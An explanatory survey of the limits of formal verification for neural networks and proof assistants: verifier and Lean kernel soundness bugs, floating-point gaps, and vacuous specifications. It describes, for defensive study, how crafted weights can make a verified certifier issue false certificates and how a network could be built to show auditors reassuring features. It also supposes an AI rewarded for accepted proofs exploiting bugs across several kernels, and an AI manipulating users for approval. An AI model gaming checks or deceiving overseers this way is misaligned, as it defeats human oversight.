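| Average pooling, 25 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 6 or 9 | 3 or 9 | 0 |
| Tanh units, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The 2023 version of Marabou falsely verified 29 of the 206 cases. The 2024 version and the fourth verifier, PyRAT, made no false claims, but neither supports vision transformers, which accounted for 19 of the 29 errors.

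The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the package both tools use to calculate bounds. An average pooling layer slides a window across an image and outputs the average of the numbers inside it. The package assumed that the window always moves by its own width. In the benchmark's networks it moved by a different amount, so the package computed bounds for a layer that wasn't in the network, without any warning. Its developers used the test cases to fix the bug. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how their tool used Gurobi, a commercial solver, but the cause remains unknown.

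A clean result on the benchmark is weaker evidence than a failure. On the networks with a single convolutional layer, PyRAT verified 25% of the ordinary problems and α,β-CROWN up to 45%. A verifier that runs out of time returns no false result, so bugs in the code it never finishes running go unnoticed. The networks are also tiny, with at most 75 inputs and two labels, because existing verifiers struggle with larger ones. The pooling bug came to light only because the benchmark's designers happened to choose an unusual window movement. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers train new networks by the same method whenever they add support for a new kind of layer.

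### How independent the second opinion is

The usual protection against a bug in one checker is to run another. In a March blog post, de Moura argued that Lean's users already had this protection, because at least one independent kernel had caught each past bug. The bugs of July and August tested that argument.

The July case barely supports checking proofs with an independent kernel. A current copy of nanoda rejected the Collatz disproof, but a copy from the week before accepted it. Lean4lean, an independent kernel that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported its treatment of data types from the official code. De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof had to exploit two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels.

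Then in August, nanoda accepted one of the false proofs too. Lean's developers wrote that they believed lean4lean did not have that bug. If they are right, some kernel did reject the false proof in every published case, as de Moura had argued. But lean4lean would have given no protection as a second kernel in July, nor would nanoda in August, and nobody could have known in advance which one to use.

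Using independent kernels helps most against accidental errors. If two kernels each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both would accept the same bad proof only about one time in a million. That calculation doesn't apply when someone searches for a proof that passes both. They need only find a bug in each kernel and a way to combine them, as in Kumar's AI-assisted proof. An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs during training might look for such combinations without being asked.

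Separately developed checkers can also share a component, and therefore its bugs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are competing verifiers from different developers, but while both depended on the auto_LiRPA package, their agreement on a pooling network could not rule out a bug in that package. In lean4lean's case, the shared part was a design carried over from the official Lean kernel, not a package.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a harsher lesson from the July bug. Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Storing complete proof terms so that other programs can recheck them takes a lot of memory, and Paulson compared this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't start either.

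Isabelle uses an older design that Robin Milner developed around half a century ago. It doesn't need to store proofs, because a theorem is a protected kind of data that only the kernel's functions can create, one function for each rule of logic. Paulson also argues that systems with proof terms put too much into the kernel. Isabelle builds its data types outside the kernel from simpler principles, so a mistake like the one in July would probably make a definition fail rather than allow a proof of False. Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

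Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda rejected all of the other flaws that Selsam's AI system had found. This answers part of the criticism, although nobody discovered those flaws by running nanoda. A second check is still very useful to someone who receives proofs from an untrusted source, because nanoda would have rejected an exploit that only works on the official kernel. The lack of accidental discoveries may simply mean that honest proofs hardly ever trigger kernel bugs.

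De Moura also defended proof terms on other grounds. After the July bug, some people suggested restricting metaprograms so that they couldn't build such input. He called this misguided, because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or change its memory, and the kernel must be able to reject a bad proof by itself, in its own process. A separate process can check a proof only if the proof exists as data that one program can pass to another. In Milner's design, a theorem normally exists only inside the program that created it.

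### Proving the kernel correct

A more ambitious defence is to prove the kernel sound. People did this first for a simpler logic. In 2022 a team that included Kumar presented Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light with a soundness proof that extends down to the machine code.

Lean's logic has more features and is harder to verify. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports a proof that parts of the kernel are correct, and the work had already led the developers to find and fix a soundness bug. But when the Collatz disproof appeared, Carneiro's Lean4Lean proof did not yet cover the kind of data type involved. De Moura thinks that trying to verify that part would have exposed the bug behind the disproof.

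*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, October 2026) announced two kernels with more complete proofs. Claude models, closely supervised by Breitner, wrote con-leche in Lean and proved it consistent. They proved that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which is an interpretation that makes every accepted theorem true. No interpretation makes False true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. De Moura expects the verification of lean4lean to be finished within months.

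That proof's own trusted base includes the consistency of the set theory it uses. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. The trusted base also includes the official Lean kernel, which checked the proof, so a bug there could in principle have let a false theorem through. The circularity is limited, because a kernel bug matters here only if con-leche's own proof triggers it, whereas an attacker can use any proof that does. Anyone can also recheck con-leche's proof with other kernels. Finally, the theorem describes con-leche's algorithm, but people run a compiled version of it, and the memory and arithmetic flaws in the August table show that compiled code can go wrong even when the algorithm is right.

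To guard against compiler and runtime faults, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The result, con-ron, has a different compiler and runtime system, so such a fault could make both checkers accept a wrong proof only if it affected both languages.

These kernels are already practical for large bodies of mathematics. Con-leche checks the 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. Lean now includes four additional kernels, and one command rechecks a project with all of them and with a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption. De Moura warns that the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of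 which has more than 50 million lines. Formal explanations of large networks would be far larger than that if they are anything like the size ARC expects.

Checking a proof with more kernels does not catch misformalisation. To show this, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2026, all six kernel checks on a public website that runs Comparator accepted it.

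### Certificates for network verifiers

Network verifiers could have the same protection as proof assistants if they returned something that a simpler program could check. Zhou and colleagues mention some that already do this, producing an independently checkable proof for each verdict.

In the one-number example from the previous section, the MLP returns r(x), the transcoder returns 0.8 × r(x), and x lies between −1 and 1. The claim is that the MLP's output never exceeds the transcoder's by more than 0.2. A verifier may try many ways of dividing the range before it finds one that works, but its certificate only has to record the one that worked, which here is a split at zero. Below zero, both outputs are 0, so their difference is 0. Above zero, r(x) is x, so the difference is x − 0.8x = 0.2x. The certificate also records the step of multiplying x ≤ 1 by 0.2, which gives 0.2x ≤ 0.2. A checker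 has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole range, that each formula follows from the network's weights, and that the multiplication is correct, which a few pages of code could do.

For a real network, each case contains many inequalities, and the certificate lists a multiplier for each one. The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier and adds the results. If the property could fail in that case, the sum could never be a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 0.1, so a certificate that produces one rules out failure there. A bug in the search, in a package like auto_LiRPA or in an outside solver might cause the verifier to produce a bad certificate, but the checker would reject it. The checker would have caught the pooling bug only if it had its own, correct description of the pooling layer.

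Certificates can take a lot of computation because they must cover so many cases. Each unit that replaces negative values with zero may need a case for each side of its bend, so 20 such units can require about a million cases. The arithmetic must also be exact or allow for rounding. According to Zhou and colleagues, each existing method works with one particular verifier and can't test most of the others. Hidden counterexamples work with any verifier, but they can only reveal that it is unsound, whereas a checked certificate gives a reason to believe a particular verdict, even one from a verifier with known bugs.

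## Gaps between the verified model and the deployed one

Even a correct checker only accepts theorems about M, the mathematical copy of the network. M usually uses real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits and add up to the same total in any order. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation. The deployed network may also use a shorter number format than M's author assumed, run on different hardware, or contain a layer that a conversion program changed.

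### Rounding that depends on order

By default, the main machine-learning libraries use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation with 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The format can store every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2²⁴), but the next one it can store is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a number halfway between the two, and the standard rule rounds it back down. So

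(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

Real arithmetic gives 1 both ways, and so does the 64-bit format. That format has 53 binary digits of precision, so the problem only appears at around nine quadrillion.

Each unit in a network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits these sums among many parallel threads. According to *TAO* (2025), the order of the additions can depend on how the system schedules the work, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input on different runs. Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so takes a lot of work and makes the network run slower.

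Rounding can also break a property that a proof relies on. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by 1 + |x|. A theorem that its output never falls as x rises is true of M, which uses exact arithmetic, but false of the code, which uses 32-bit arithmetic. In the code, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger input 15.0000029 gives 0.9374999.

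### Two missing terms in the accuracy proofs

In the Max-of-K proofs, the argument Q is about exact numbers, but both the program C and the networks run in floating-point arithmetic. In an appendix, Gross and colleagues set out what would close the gap. Let ε be a proven limit on the difference between what C would return in exact arithmetic and what the computer actually returned. Let ε′ be a proven limit on the difference between the network's accuracy in exact arithmetic and its accuracy in floating-point arithmetic. Then

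accuracy of the network as it runs ≥ b − ε − ε′.

If both limits were 0.001, the average bound of 0.953 for lists of four numbers would fall to 0.951. Gross and colleagues left both limits to future work but thought existing methods for verifying networks should be able to provide them.

The terms are probably small for these networks. Rounding changes an answer only if it reverses the order of the top two output scores, so it can affect only sequences where the right answer barely leads. C could in principle allow for this by counting a sequence as correct only when the lead is larger than any possible rounding error, but someone would have to prove how large that error can be.

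### False certificates from a verified certifier

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines what can happen when a guarantee leaves out a term like ε′. The guarantee is robustness, meaning that a network gives the same label to an image and to every other image within a chosen distance, or radius, of it. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in their pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.3 allows a change of 0.3 in one pixel, or of 0.1 in each of nine pixels.

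The certifier in the study relies on a number L, the most that the winning label's lead over a rival can shrink for each unit of distance. It calculates L from the weights once for each pair of labels. It then certifies an image if, for every rival label,

lead > L × radius.

Suppose the winning label leads by 4, L is 10 and the radius is 0.3. The lead can shrink by at most 3, so no image within the radius can get the rival label.

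Tobler and colleagues, who built this certifier, formally proved it correct and made it calculate with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic adds no error (ε = 0). They noted that the guarantee still assumes the network runs in exact arithmetic too. The certifier is conservative because L is a worst case over all possible inputs. Murray asked whether this conservatism is enough to offset the network's rounding error.

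Murray tested three ordinarily trained networks that recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and objects in small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). A search close to the boundary between two labels found false certificates for all three, and Murray stopped after 30 for each. These certificates had radii of only about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. At the standard radii for these networks (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141), a search of ordinary images around every certified test image found no false certificates. Rounding errors could make a certificate false at these radii only if they exceeded both the margin by which the image passed and the caution built into L, and in these networks they are far too small. Murray points out that the certificates therefore hold in practice only because of a property that the certifier never checks.

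Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray altered the weights of each network in a way that barely changed the exact function and left L the same, but made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered digit network labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius. For 24 of those, Murray found another ordinary image within the radius to which the network gave a different label. There were 204 such cases for the clothing network (2.5% of its certified images) and 370 for the photograph network (7.9%). The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss cases.

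These results matter most to someone who receives a network from a supplier they don't trust. The supplier could provide weights that pass a formally verified certifier, and the certificates could still be false for the deployed network.

### Allowing for the rounding

Murray's repair subtracts two allowances for rounding and certifies an image only if

lead − L × radius − A₁ − A₂ > 0.

A₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead calculated for the original image, and A₂ bounds it for any image within the radius. The check needs both because L only describes the exact network, without rounding. The proof goes from the calculated lead to the exact lead, uses L to bound the exact lead on a neighbouring image, and then bounds the lead the computer would calculate there. In the example above, the lead of 4 could shrink by 3, which leaves 1. The image would still pass with allowances of 0.01 each,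 but it would fail if altered weights made them a million times larger.

To calculate the allowances, the certifier follows the error through the network one layer at a time:

error after a layer ≤ (most the layer can magnify an error) × (error before it) + (rounding the layer adds).

The error starts at zero because the computer can store the input exactly. If every layer could double the error and add one unit of its own, the bound on the error would be 1 after the first layer, 3 after the second, 7 after the third, and 255 after the eighth. The rounding error a layer adds grows with the size of the numbers it handles, so the bounds are huge for altered networks with huge internal values. At each layer the certifier also has to rule out overflow, where a result is too large for the format and the computer replaces it with infinity.

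These worst-case allowances are often much larger than the real errors. Before deployment, developers can run the network on the same image in 64-bit arithmetic, which has very small rounding errors, and measure how far the 32-bit run differs from it. This measurement reduces A₁, and the sizes of the numbers in the 64-bit run help reduce A₂. The table shows the share of test images or other test cases that each version certified.

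| Network's task | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for 32-bit rounding | Also using 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |

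The photograph network loses by far the most because of its input. A colour photograph contains 3,072 numbers, so the input is large compared with the tiny change that the certificate has to cover, and the rounding allowance grows with the input. The network's size doesn't explain the loss, because the network for handwritten characters has the same hidden layers and loses about one percentage point.

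The repaired check rejected every false certificate Murray had found, and it certified nothing at the standard radii for the altered networks. It takes a few milliseconds per image on a laptop. The repair loses no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the check certifies nothing for any of the networks. This is a serious limit because specialised AI hardware may favour 16-bit and even 8-bit formats, as Manino and colleagues note.

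Murray proved the theory behind the repaired guarantee in Rocq, taking some standard properties of matrices as axioms, but the certifier that produced the results is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Murray tested it by confirming that its exact-arithmetic part gives the same results as the verified certifier on three networks. Claude Code and ChatGPT helped to write both the proofs and the program, and Murray audited the definitions, axioms and theorem statements. Tobler and colleagues' program is verified, but their theorem is about an idealised network rather than the rounded one that Murray's theorem covers.

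The theorem also assumes that the computer follows the standard rounding rules. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, breaks one of them in 32-bit arithmetic by replacing extremely small results with zero. Murray therefore ran the networks with separate, simpler code. An appendix extends the theory to cover this replacement with zero, but the extension is not yet in Rocq. The theory doesn't cover GPU routines that fuse several operations into one.

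### Networks that behave differently elsewhere

Many verifiers already allow for rounding in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this ensures only that the theorem about M holds. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact network's output, and practically sound if they always contain every output the deployed network could produce. Szász and colleagues proved that the standard ways of calculating bounds can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. They also built networks that behave differently in different computing environments and misled all eight verifiers they tested. One network, with the same weights throughout, labelled 98% of test digits correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another.

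Computing the bounds in exact arithmetic would not help, because they would still describe a network that computes exactly, not the deployed one. Szász and colleagues offer no fix. If the deployed system always adds numbers in one known order, a verifier can follow that order and get a sound bound. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that no efficient method can do this in general. Murray avoids the search by using an error limit that holds for any order of addition within a unit, but the resulting bound is looser. The Rocq proof covers only the plain left-to-right order.

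The two studies also differ on DeepZ and DeepPoly. Murray lists them among the few verifiers that are sound for a network's floating-point execution, but Szász and colleagues fooled both. This is partly because Szász and colleagues ran the verifiers in 64-bit arithmetic, and one of their networks misbehaved only in 32-bit arithmetic. But a network that depended on the order of additions also fooled both verifiers. A claim that a verifier is sound for floating-point arithmetic therefore means little unless it specifies the number format and the order of operations.

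Making a verifier sound for 32-bit arithmetic can also eliminate most of its certificates. Murray tested the GPU version of DeepPoly on five image networks, and its 32-bit setting certified almost nothing on four of them. On the photographs, the share of images both certified by DeepPoly and labelled correctly was 41% when it ignored rounding in the network, and 3% in a more generous setting that still undercounts the rounding. The share for Murray's certifier fell from 36% to 28%, but the comparison is inexact because DeepPoly was certifying a smaller region around each image. DeepPoly adds an allowance for rounding to every product it tracks, and these allowances compound through the network.

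### Saying which arithmetic a proof is about

Until recently, people writing problems for network verifiers had no standard way to specify exact or rounded arithmetic. Most tools read the network from an ONNX file and the property from a VNN-LIB file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the first version of VNN-LIB could not specify a number type and allowed only one network per problem. People who wanted to compare two networks had to merge them first, so the verifier examined a file that nobody would deploy.

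Version 2.0 adds number types and a precise mathematical meaning for each property, which Roy and colleagues formalised in the proof assistant Agda. The network's meaning still comes from ONNX, which has no formal definition. A working group has been developing one for part of the format since 2024, but it had no release date as of 2026. Until that definition exists, two programs can read the same file and legitimately compute slightly different functions.

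The organisers of the annual competition for network verifiers have to deal with such differences when they judge results. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers reran every counterexample in one fixed version of a standard program. A counterexample now overturns another tool's proof only if it meets the limits exactly in that run. If its output misses them by up to 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the other tool is not penalised.

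The organisers acknowledge that their reference run also rounds, so it may not match the exact arithmetic many verifiers assume. In principle, a verifier could lose 150 points for proving something that is true of the exact network. Most verifiers face this risk. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou and CORA, which Ladner and Althoff help to develop, among the tools that assume exact arithmetic. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor rather than a GPU.

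### Verifying the code that runs

Another response is to skip M and verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues wrote neural network code in C and gave it to eight general-purpose software verifiers, which model the computer's arithmetic bit by bit. Their benchmark has 912 problems with known answers, ranging from single functions such as SoftSign to complete networks with up to 170,000 weights. On average, a verifier got 11% of the problems right, got 3% wrong, and returned no verdict on the rest, so more than one in five verdicts was wrong.

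Tools that verify C programs have to make assumptions about the mathematical functions in the standard library, whose outputs can differ between implementations. Manino and colleagues tried adding explicit code for these functions, but this hardly improved the tools' results. A proof about C code would also not cover the GPU routines that most large networks run on.

Developers normally write a network in a library such as PyTorch, convert it to ONNX and pass the result to a verifier. Any conversion can change the network. Some converters record only the operations that ran on one example input, so they drop any branch that the example didn't take. Others may handle the edges of an image differently from the original network. The verifier can then correctly certify a network that differs from the deployed one. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent this by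 using one definition of the network for both running it and proving its properties.

In TorchLean, a developer writes the network in Lean, which translates it into a list of operations with exact mathematical definitions. Lean can evaluate the same list with real numbers for a proof, with intervals to bound the outputs over a region, or with 32-bit numbers to run the network. Outside programs can propose bounds, but Lean accepts a result only after checking it against the list.

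Lean's kernel can't reason about the computer's built-in floating-point numbers, so George and colleagues defined 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit in Lean. They also wrote a simpler model for proofs, which calculates each result exactly and then rounds it, and proved that the two agree on basic arithmetic as long as nothing overflows. With the bit-by-bit version, one stage of a search for a safe controller took 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long as the approximately 0.015 seconds it took in PyTorch.

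For speed, TorchLean can call GPU routines instead. Nobody has proved that these routines match the Lean definitions, so George and colleagues record the match as an assumption that they can test but not guarantee. The checking can also depend on unverified arithmetic. On 30 handwritten-digit problems, TorchLean's checker certified 6, while an outside solver reported success on 13. To certify those 6, the checker recalculated the bounds with the computer's built-in floating-point arithmetic, which the kernel can't inspect.

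TorchLean also supports only the operations defined in it, far fewer than PyTorch offers. To deploy the network in another system, a company has to translate it again, and the theorem doesn't cover that translation.

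## Specifications that miss what was meant

Even if the checker has no bugs and M matches the deployed network exactly, including its rounding, the statement the checker accepts may not be the one people wanted.

The misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture that passed six kernel checks was a deliberate demonstration, but most misformalisations are accidents. The best-documented cases are in ordinary software, where AI systems now write many verified programs. Theorems about neural networks have the same form, so they can go wrong in the same ways.

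A program's specification usually has a precondition P and a postcondition Q. It is written {P} program {Q}, which means that if P holds of the input, Q holds of the output after the program runs. For a neural network, P corresponds to the input region and Q to the required label or score. Feng and Sergey (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, point out that any program passes if P is "false", because no input satisfies it, or if Q is "true", because every output does. Hardly anyone would write either by accident, but a specification can come close to one of them and still look sensible.

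### Definitions that mean something else

Formal languages use familiar symbols, sometimes with unfamiliar meanings. Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so 3 − 5 is 0. Feng and Sergey found that this rule breaks a specification in CLEVER, a collection of programming tasks with Lean specifications. The task is to write a whole number in binary and put "db" at each end, so that 32 becomes "db100000db". The specification removes the ends and turns each remaining character into a digit by subtracting 48, the character code of "0". The code of "1" is 49, so "1" correctly becomes 1. But the code of "/" is 47, and 47 − 48 is 0 in Lean, so the specification accepts "db/db" as an answer for 0.

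The specification also doesn't require each digit to be 0 or 1. The letter P has character code 80, which gives the "digit" 32, so a program could return "dbPdb" for the input 32 and still pass.

Another example comes from *Verina* (2025), a benchmark of 189 hand-curated Lean tasks. One task is to find the last position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number isn't there. The specification looks up the entry at the returned position and compares it with the number. Lean's lookup returns 0 when the position doesn't exist. So if the list is empty and the number is 0, the specification accepts position 0 as correct, although the list has no positions.

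Proofs about networks also depend on small choices like these. A Max-of-K network answers correctly if the true maximum gets the highest output score. If someone formalised this as "at least as high as every other score" instead of "higher than every other score", ties would be allowed, and a network that gave all 64 answers the same score would count as 100% accurate.

### Assumptions that cannot hold

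A claim about every input that satisfies a condition is automatically true when no input satisfies it. Suppose someone specifies a box of allowed inputs for a network verifier but swaps the lower and upper limits for one pixel, so that the pixel must be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4. The box is then empty, so it is trivially true that any network labels every input in it correctly and that any transcoder exactly matches any MLP on it. A verifier that doesn't first check that the box contains at least one input could report success.

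An assumption can also be possible in general but false of the program being verified. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found this in *Verified but Vacuous* when they reproduced a published method for generating verified code. The method has an AI model write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, before translating them into Python. The example in its prompt has a list of tests instead of a postcondition, and each test states the expected output for one input. During verification, Dafny assumes that the tests pass without running them. If the program gives a wrong answer, the assumption is false, but verification still succeeds.

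Vempaty and colleagues ran the method with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems. They measured the share of accepted programs that had any postcondition, and the share that had one referring to a definition in a separate specification.

| Problem set | Programs the verifier accepted | With any postcondition | With one tied to a separate specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
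| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

For about 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs, the verifier had therefore proved properties such as termination, but nothing about the program's answer. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single acceptance rate, not the method, which was never meant to prove more. They also warn against reading too much into the last column, because a good postcondition need not refer to a separate file.

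### Properties that are too weak

The specification for finding a number's last position has a worse fault than the faulty lookup. It restricts answers of 0 or more and the answer −1, but no other negative numbers. A program that always returned −2, without reading the list, would satisfy it for every input. Requiring the answer to lie between −1 and the last position in the list fixes this.

Vempaty and colleagues found similar faults in specifications that an AI model wrote. In an early audit of their own system, they found a postcondition that only required the result to be at least 0. A program that returned 0 satisfied it, although 0 was the wrong answer. They then made the system reject any program whose postconditions didn't refer to the separate specification. This test takes less than a hundredth of a second, and it rejected about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted in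 the audit.

Passing the test doesn't show that the definition in the specification is a good one. Every program the finished system produced passed it, but 11.5% of the verified programs on one set of Rust problems and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Faulty tests or mistakes in the translation from Dafny to Rust could explain some of these failures, but Vempaty and colleagues treat the failure rates as a rough measure of how often the specification missed the requirement.

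A vacuous bound such as "at least 0%" is obviously worthless, but a weak property is harder to notice because it may have a reassuring name. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a definition called MaxCorrect, which is meant to describe the largest number in a list but accepts any non-negative number. For the list 5, 3, 7, a program can return 0 and still have a certificate that refers to MaxCorrect.

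A measure of interpretability can fail in the same way, since a replacement network whose features never change gets a perfect score for stability under paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff imagine building such a network by adding constants to a few harmless-looking features, large enough to keep them always active. A safety auditor would then see the same reassuring features for every request, even if the model itself was unsafe.

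### What lean-zip's proofs left out

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher set a Claude agent to attack lean-zip over a weekend in April 2026. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. For about 19 hours, the agent ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs and watch for crashes. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the code that Lean had generated from lean-zip.

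It did find two bugs elsewhere. A ZIP archive records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip's archive parser used this number without comparing it with the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose recorded size was several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The agents that built lean-zip had proved nothing about the archive parser.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requests memory for an array, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If the request is for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the total wraps around to 23. The program then reads data into a space that is far too small. Every proof about a compiled Lean program has this runtime in its trusted base.

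The researcher found the verified code impressively robust and compared the result with tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a verified core. A 2011 study found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation steps.

The theorem about decompression also guarantees less than the word "correct" suggests. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. It covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, not files crafted by an attacker. The project proved other results about the compression format, so it doesn't depend on this theorem alone.

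Announcements can lead readers to think more was verified than was. In October 2025 the company Succinct announced an effort to formally verify all the core "chips" (software components) of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces proofs that a program ran correctly. Cody Gunton later explained on an Ethereum Foundation site that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system, and he listed its known limits and further gaps found since.

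### A claim with its limits attached

Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs fuzzers on open-source libraries through small test programs that pass arbitrary data to some of a library's functions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude turned such tests into proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 test programs covering 123 libraries exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs are about the compiled code, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

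This property avoids most of the errors described above because it doesn't depend on what each library is for. "Does not crash" means the same for an image decoder as for a network protocol, so one definition serves all 123 libraries. The claim also includes its limits, so a reader can tell that it doesn't cover a function that no test program calls, or a version of the library compiled for another type of processor.

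However, the proofs establish little about whether the libraries give the right answers. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file could satisfy them. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) puts the size of the project at a billion lines of Rocq. Keles is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people mean many different things when they call a system formally verified.

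### Goals nobody has written down

For many systems, people haven't agreed on what a specification should say. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the software verification company Galois, describes an attempt to specify the PDF format. Galois worked on it for several years with the association that maintains the PDF standard. Users tend to blame the PDF reader when a file doesn't open, so every reader repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. In a large collection, most files were neither clearly valid nor clearly bad. The specification Galois ended up with matched neither what PDF readers do nor what anyone agreed they should do.

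According to the essay, the most useful specifications are mathematically clean and easy to reason about. They describe behavior at a clear boundary between the system and everything else. The system's designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system does. Compilers and cryptographic libraries can have specifications like this, but Galois thinks such systems are a tiny, unrepresentative niche.

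Accuracy on the Max-of-K task meets all these conditions. The score depends only on the four input numbers and the network's answer, and a one-line program can compute it. Nobody disputes that the largest of 40, 62, 3 and 0 is 62, and further training won't change that.

Harm is hard to specify formally. A model's output usually does harm through what people do with it afterwards, so a definition would have to cover the world outside the model. A paragraph about a medicine's toxic dose, for example, could help a nurse or a poisoner. People also disagree about what counts as harm, and a new discovery can make a harmless fact dangerous.

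ARC's plan to train a model against an estimate of catastrophe still needs a definition of catastrophe. The definition could be a function that scores states of the world instead of the model's outputs, and it could be too slow to be practical. A researcher at ARC, writing under the heading "Aligned to What?", calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and thinks ARC won't be able to test techniques for it for years. Few people have both the strong understanding of ARC's methods and the decent knowledge of other alignment research needed to work on it.

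The researcher doesn't expect any short list of mathematical rules to capture morality. The alternatives are for an AI system to defer to people's later judgement, or to its own best guess at what an idealised version of them would want. The researcher favours an AI that helps its user stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. But if someone formalises this as a high score whenever the user later approves of the result, an AI could earn that score by making the world better or by influencing the user's opinion of it. The researcher suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train a model to do either, depending entirely on the specification.

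One shortcut is to define harm by the output of another network, a classifier trained on examples that people have labelled as harmful. The classifier is a definite mathematical function, so a proof or an estimate could in principle be about its output. But its mistakes become part of the specification, so a limit on how often it flags harm does not limit how often harm occurs. Nobody can read the specification either, because it is now a list of weights.

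A definition of honesty has to compare what a model outputs with what it believes, because a false answer may be an honest mistake. Someone therefore has to find where in the network the model represents its beliefs. In a compact proof, a wrong explanation only weakens the bound, because the checker doesn't rely on it being correct. But if the theorem is that the model never contradicts a particular internal signal for "true", the explanation that identified that signal is part of the specification. If the signal really tracks whether a claim sounds familiar, the checker could accept a valid proof about a model that lies. A theorem that the feature labelled "mould growth" stays inactive would have the same problem, because a language model wrote that label after looking at some examples.

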